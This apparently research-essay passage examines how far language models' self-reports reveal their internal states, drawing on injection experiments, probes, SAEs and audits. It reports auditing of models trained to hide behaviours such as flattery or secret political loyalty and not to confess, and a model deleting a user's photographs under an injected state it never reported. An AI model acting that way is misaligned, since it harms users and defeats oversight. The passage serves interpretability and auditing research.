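Researchers could run a similar study on language models in which people read passages that activate an undescribed SAE feature, then predict where it activates in new text. A second group would read passages for a different feature, to control for practice. Paulo and Belrose's odd-one-out test measures a similar skill, but it doesn't let people learn the feature first.

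## Deciding what a model's answer shows

People who want to know whether a model is in a particular state usually start by asking it. The model might say no, confidently describe a state, or answer "I have no word for it". The more likely the model would have been to give the same answer in a different state, the less the answer shows about its actual state.

### When the model says no

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a state is present after the model has said "no":

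P(present | "no") = P("no" | present) × P(present) / P("no")

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that, before anyone asks, the chance that the state is present is 0.3. If the state is absent, the model says "no" with probability 0.95. If the state is present and the model can report it, the model says "no" with probability 0.2. If the state is present but the model can't report it, the model answers as if the state were absent, so the probability of a "no" is again 0.95.

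If the model can report 90% of such states, the probability of a "no" when the state is present is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.275. The chance that the state is present after a "no" is then

0.3 × 0.275 / (0.3 × 0.275 + 0.7 × 0.95) = 0.11

| Share of such states the model can report | Probability of "no" if the state is present | Chance it is present after "no" | Chance it is present after "yes" |
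|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.275 | 0.11 | 0.86 |
| 10% | 0.875 | 0.28 | 0.52 |

If the model can report only 10% of such states, a "no" lowers the chance that the state is present from 0.3 to 0.28. A "yes" is still useful, because in this example the model rarely says "yes" when the state is absent.

Asking again doesn't solve the problem, because even if the model's answers were independent, a long run of "no" would rule out only the states it can report. So the chance could never fall below 0.04 in the top row or 0.28 in the bottom one. The bottom row is probably the better guide to states without words, since Gemma detected injected concepts more often when they were easy to put into words.

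A "no" can also be uninformative when the state has a common name. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) injected a direction that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of sadness, fear and other unpleasant states. The models did a neutral task under the injection and then chose between "pain", "sadness", "fear", a push with no emotional content, and "nothing". Qwen2.5 32B reported that nothing had changed in all 17,640 of its reports, including those where Ferrara had injected nothing, so a "no" from this model doesn't change how likely it is that the state is present.

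The information was still present when the models began their reports, since a probe at that point could tell pain from sadness with 98–100% accuracy. Ferrara also trained adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, to report the injected state, and the adapters were right on all the new tasks for pain, sadness and fear. The models' failure to report the state did not depend on switching the injection off before asking. Even with the direction on throughout, at about the strength that changed behaviour in earlier work, the models named pain in at most 1.9% of reports.

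### Finding out why the answer never changes

A model's output scores may contain information about the correct answer even when the model always gives the same answer. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) tested a small Qwen3 model on whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time. Its "yes" score still usually exceeded its "no" score by more when the conclusion was valid. This held for 89% of pairs of one valid and one invalid conclusion.

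The model failed because even the invalid conclusions had a gap above zero. Requiring a larger gap before counting the answer as "yes" raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Four worked examples in the prompt did about as well, mostly by moving the gaps so that zero became a sensible cutoff. Villuri and colleagues use the gap and a probe together to distinguish three problems:

| Does the yes–no gap track the state? | Does a probe track it? | Likely problem | What to try |
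|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The cutoff is in the wrong place | Move the cutoff or give examples |
| No | Yes | The information does not reach the answer | Look inside the model |
| No | No | There is no sign that the model represents the state | Other probes or layers, or accept the "no" |

Ferrara's results for Llama 3.1 8B fit the middle row. Injecting joy raised the log probability of the answer "joy" by 1.06, but injecting pain lowered that of "pain" by only 0.01, so moving a cutoff would not have helped.

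Training can also fix a model's answer in advance. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) traced statements about consciousness through the training of two families of small models whose developers had published the intermediate stages. The standard denial of consciousness was almost absent from the general text the models learned from first, but common in the example dialogues that later taught them to act as assistants. Šekrst concludes that a trained denial is no better evidence than a trained claim to be conscious, because neither depends on whether the model is conscious.

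Removing a trained denial does not make the answers informative either. Ferrara also tested Qwen2.5 7B with an adapter that other researchers had trained to stop the model from denying feelings. Under one wording of the question, the model replaced its fixed denial with another fixed answer, "a pattern with no emotional character", which it gave in 90–96% of trials whether or not Ferrara had injected anything.

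### When the model describes a state

A confident description may only be the nearest word the model has. Ferrara trained an adapter for Qwen2.5 7B to report six injected directions, including pain, fear and joy, then injected others that were not in the training. The model reported sadness as pain in every trial and anger as fear in 70%. It reported calm as "nothing", although it could have answered "something else". Training had never rewarded the correct labels for these states, so the errors aren't surprising, but it would not have rewarded a correct description of a state without words either.

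The word a model gives may also be unrelated to its internal state. In the injection trials of *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Qwen named the wrong concept 4,733 times, and 75% of those answers were "apple". Comparing a hundred reports on different injections would show that "apple" was a default answer.

A model's numerical ratings of its own state are not necessarily more reliable than its verbal descriptions. When researchers push the model's activations along an emotional direction, its rating changes as expected. But *Don't Ask* (2026) reports that the rating often follows a probe for some other concept more closely than the probe for the concept in the question. Asking the question can also change the state being rated.

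Even an accurate description may give no evidence about the model's state. In Lindsey's example, a model correctly calls itself a transformer because it was trained to, not because it examined its own structure. Researchers can use three tests to check whether a description reflects the model's state.

Researchers can test an explanation of a model's behaviour by using it to make predictions. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) does this by editing the prompt. Gemma 3 27B misread the range of a function with parameters called "max" and "min", and the proposed explanation was that the names had misled it. Renaming the parameters reduced the error from 26 of 30 answers to 1 of 30, as the explanation predicted. A description of an internal state should likewise predict which new passages activate the state and which edits switch it off. Plug-in evaluation applies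 the same idea to definitions of new words.

Researchers can also test whether a model's answer depends on its internal state by changing that state while keeping the text the same. If the model labels the state "caution", strengthening or weakening it should change how often the model outputs that label. Changing an unrelated state by the same amount should not have this effect.

Finally, researchers can compare a model's answer about itself with its answer about something else. When Ferrara injected a strong pain direction throughout, Llama named pain in 37.8% of reports about itself. Under the same injection, it also found pain in 38.3% of neutral passages that it was told someone else had written, so the injection was making it talk about pain whether or not the question was about itself.

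The same comparison works for questions about behaviour. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked twelve models how often they would do things such as abandon a correct answer under pressure, then measured how often they did. Even when the models saw the exact test questions, their predictions correlated with their behaviour at only 0.24 on average. The correlation was 0.28 when the same models were asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead. The models apparently drew on what they knew about AI assistants, not on anything particular to themselves.

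If a description passes some of these tests and fails others in a regular way, it is probably close to what the representation means, but not exact. "Sadness, except when the text is about money" is a better description than "sadness", and the exceptions may show how the representation differs from the word.

### When the model says it has no word

A model in a state that has no name might honestly answer "I have no word for it", but it could also produce the phrase by imitation, because people often write that a feeling is beyond words. If the model gives this answer just as often when nobody has changed its internal state, the answer is not evidence of such a state.

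The model may also have failed to produce a word that exists. In *Before the Word*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) gave three small models descriptions of 200 everyday objects and asked for the objects' names. A model sometimes failed to name an object even though it could pick the right description from four when given the name. Cárdenas Piepereit draws an analogy with people's tip-of-the-tongue experiences but does not suggest that the models feel that they know a word. These failures show why a questioner should offer the model a choice of words before accepting that none fits.

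Even if none of the offered words fits an internal state, a model can show that it has access to the state by learning to label cases of it from examples, as in Ji-An's metacognitive monitoring experiment. If the model labels cases correctly when the text gives no clue to the right label, its answer "I have no word for it" was a fair report.

### Asking, probing and searching

Each way of investigating a state requires something different from the people and from the model:

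| Method | What people need first | What the model needs | Main way to go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A question in words | A word for the state | Access to the state and the word | A false denial or a neighbouring word |
| Examples or comparisons | Cases that differ in the state | Access to the state | The model infers the answer from the text |
| A probe | Labelled cases | Activations that contain the information | The model doesn't use what the probe finds |
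| Unsupervised search, such as an SAE | A way to choose among the results | Activations that contain the information | The search misses the state or returns an artefact |

A probe is useful when people have a concept that the model can't or doesn't report. *Structured but Silent* (2026) classifies requests by the capabilities they require, using either a probe on Llama 3.1 8B or the model's own answers after four examples. Only the probe got all three labels right in 29.6% of cases, and only the model did in 3.6%. The probe worked whether or not the model had learned the words for these concepts, but people still needed the concepts to label the requests.

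Researchers who inject a direction know when they added it, so they can label examples without naming a concept. Ferrara's probes learned from such labels. The same method would work for a direction that nobody can describe, and would show whether information about it reaches the point where the model answers. But researchers would first have to find that direction without labels.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that SAEs have a mixed record because researchers use them both to act on concepts they already have in mind and to discover unknown ones. The disappointing results concern known concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues built classifiers for 113 tasks, such as recognising the names of basketball players, and those that used SAE features did no better than those that used the activations directly. Wu and colleagues found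 that simple prompting beat SAEs both at detecting a given concept and at making a model write about it. After results like these, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAE research a lower priority.

The encouraging results come from questions whose answers nobody specified in advance. Movva and colleagues wanted to know what makes people click on headlines. They trained an SAE on representations of the headlines, picked the features that predicted clicks, and had a language model describe them. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than other methods, and people rated them more helpful. Peng and colleagues also cite the study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds, which found mechanisms that would have been hard to guess beforehand.

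Their argument is a good reason to use SAEs when looking for states without words, but their evidence doesn't show that SAEs can find such states. By an "unknown" concept they mean one that the researcher could not have picked out in advance as the answer. The concept itself may be familiar, as "surprise" would be if it turned out to predict clicks. They also define a concept by its description in ordinary language. If nobody could describe an SAE feature, researchers could not turn it into a hypothesis about headlines or check it by having people label headlines for it.

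High scores for descriptions would not be conclusive either. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, SAEs whose directions had to stay close to their random starting values scored 0.87, and fully trained ones scored 0.90.

### When asking loses little

One can reasonably argue that none of this matters much in practice. A person who questions a model usually has a decision to make, such as whether to trust its advice. If the states that affect the decision are ones the model reasons with in words, ordinary questions can reveal them, and the person can ignore a nameless state that tracks line breaks or punctuation. The J-space results support this view, since the states that Claude could report were also the ones it used in flexible reasoning.

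Comparisons of auditing methods also support it. In *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent tried to identify hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, in 56 specially trained models. With an ordinary chat interface, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which had another model write varied text for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. SAEs gave little benefit. Karvonen and colleagues likewise found that an agent given SAEs, natural language autoencoders or activation oracles predicted how an edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour no better than it did with the transcript alone.

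These results favour studying what a model writes, which is different from believing what it says about itself. The models in AuditBench had been trained not to confess and rarely did, so the agent often had to work from other things they wrote. Every hidden behaviour also had a name. Karvonen and colleagues removed cases where small changes in wording shifted the output for no apparent reason, because they did not expect any property people can currently describe to predict these shifts. A state without words might show up in just those cases, although putting them back did not change the overall result.

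The stronger objection is that a state can affect an important choice without appearing in the model's answers. Ferrara gave Qwen2.5 32B a choice between a button that would delete the user's photographs and one that would turn on a desk lamp. The model deleted the photographs in 80% of trials with the pain direction injected and 29% with a sadness direction of the same size. Yet it never named the pain in the main reporting experiments, and it did so in only 2.2% of reports when a strong injection stayed on while it answered. Ferrara created the state artificially, so the result doesn't show how often unreported states affect choices in ordinary use.

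### Choosing how to investigate

How far to go depends on what the answers have shown so far and on the cost of missing something:

1. A question in words is enough if the state has an ordinary name and the model's answers have changed correctly when researchers switched that state on and off. It may also be enough if a wrong answer would do little harm.
2. If there is no good name, or the model gives the same answer every time, ask by examples or comparisons. Show the model some labelled cases and have it label new ones, or ask which of two cases is more like a third. Check that a reader with only the text can't do equally well. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, asking models to compare two situations raised the correlation with their behaviour from 0.04 to 0.22, though much of that gain may have come from general knowledge about AI assistants.
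3. Look inside the model if these answers are also uninformative, if training has targeted the answer, or if missing the state would be costly. Use a probe if labelled cases exist and an unsupervised search if they don't. When a search finds a direction that affects the model's behaviour, inject it and ask by examples again, this time knowing when the state is present.
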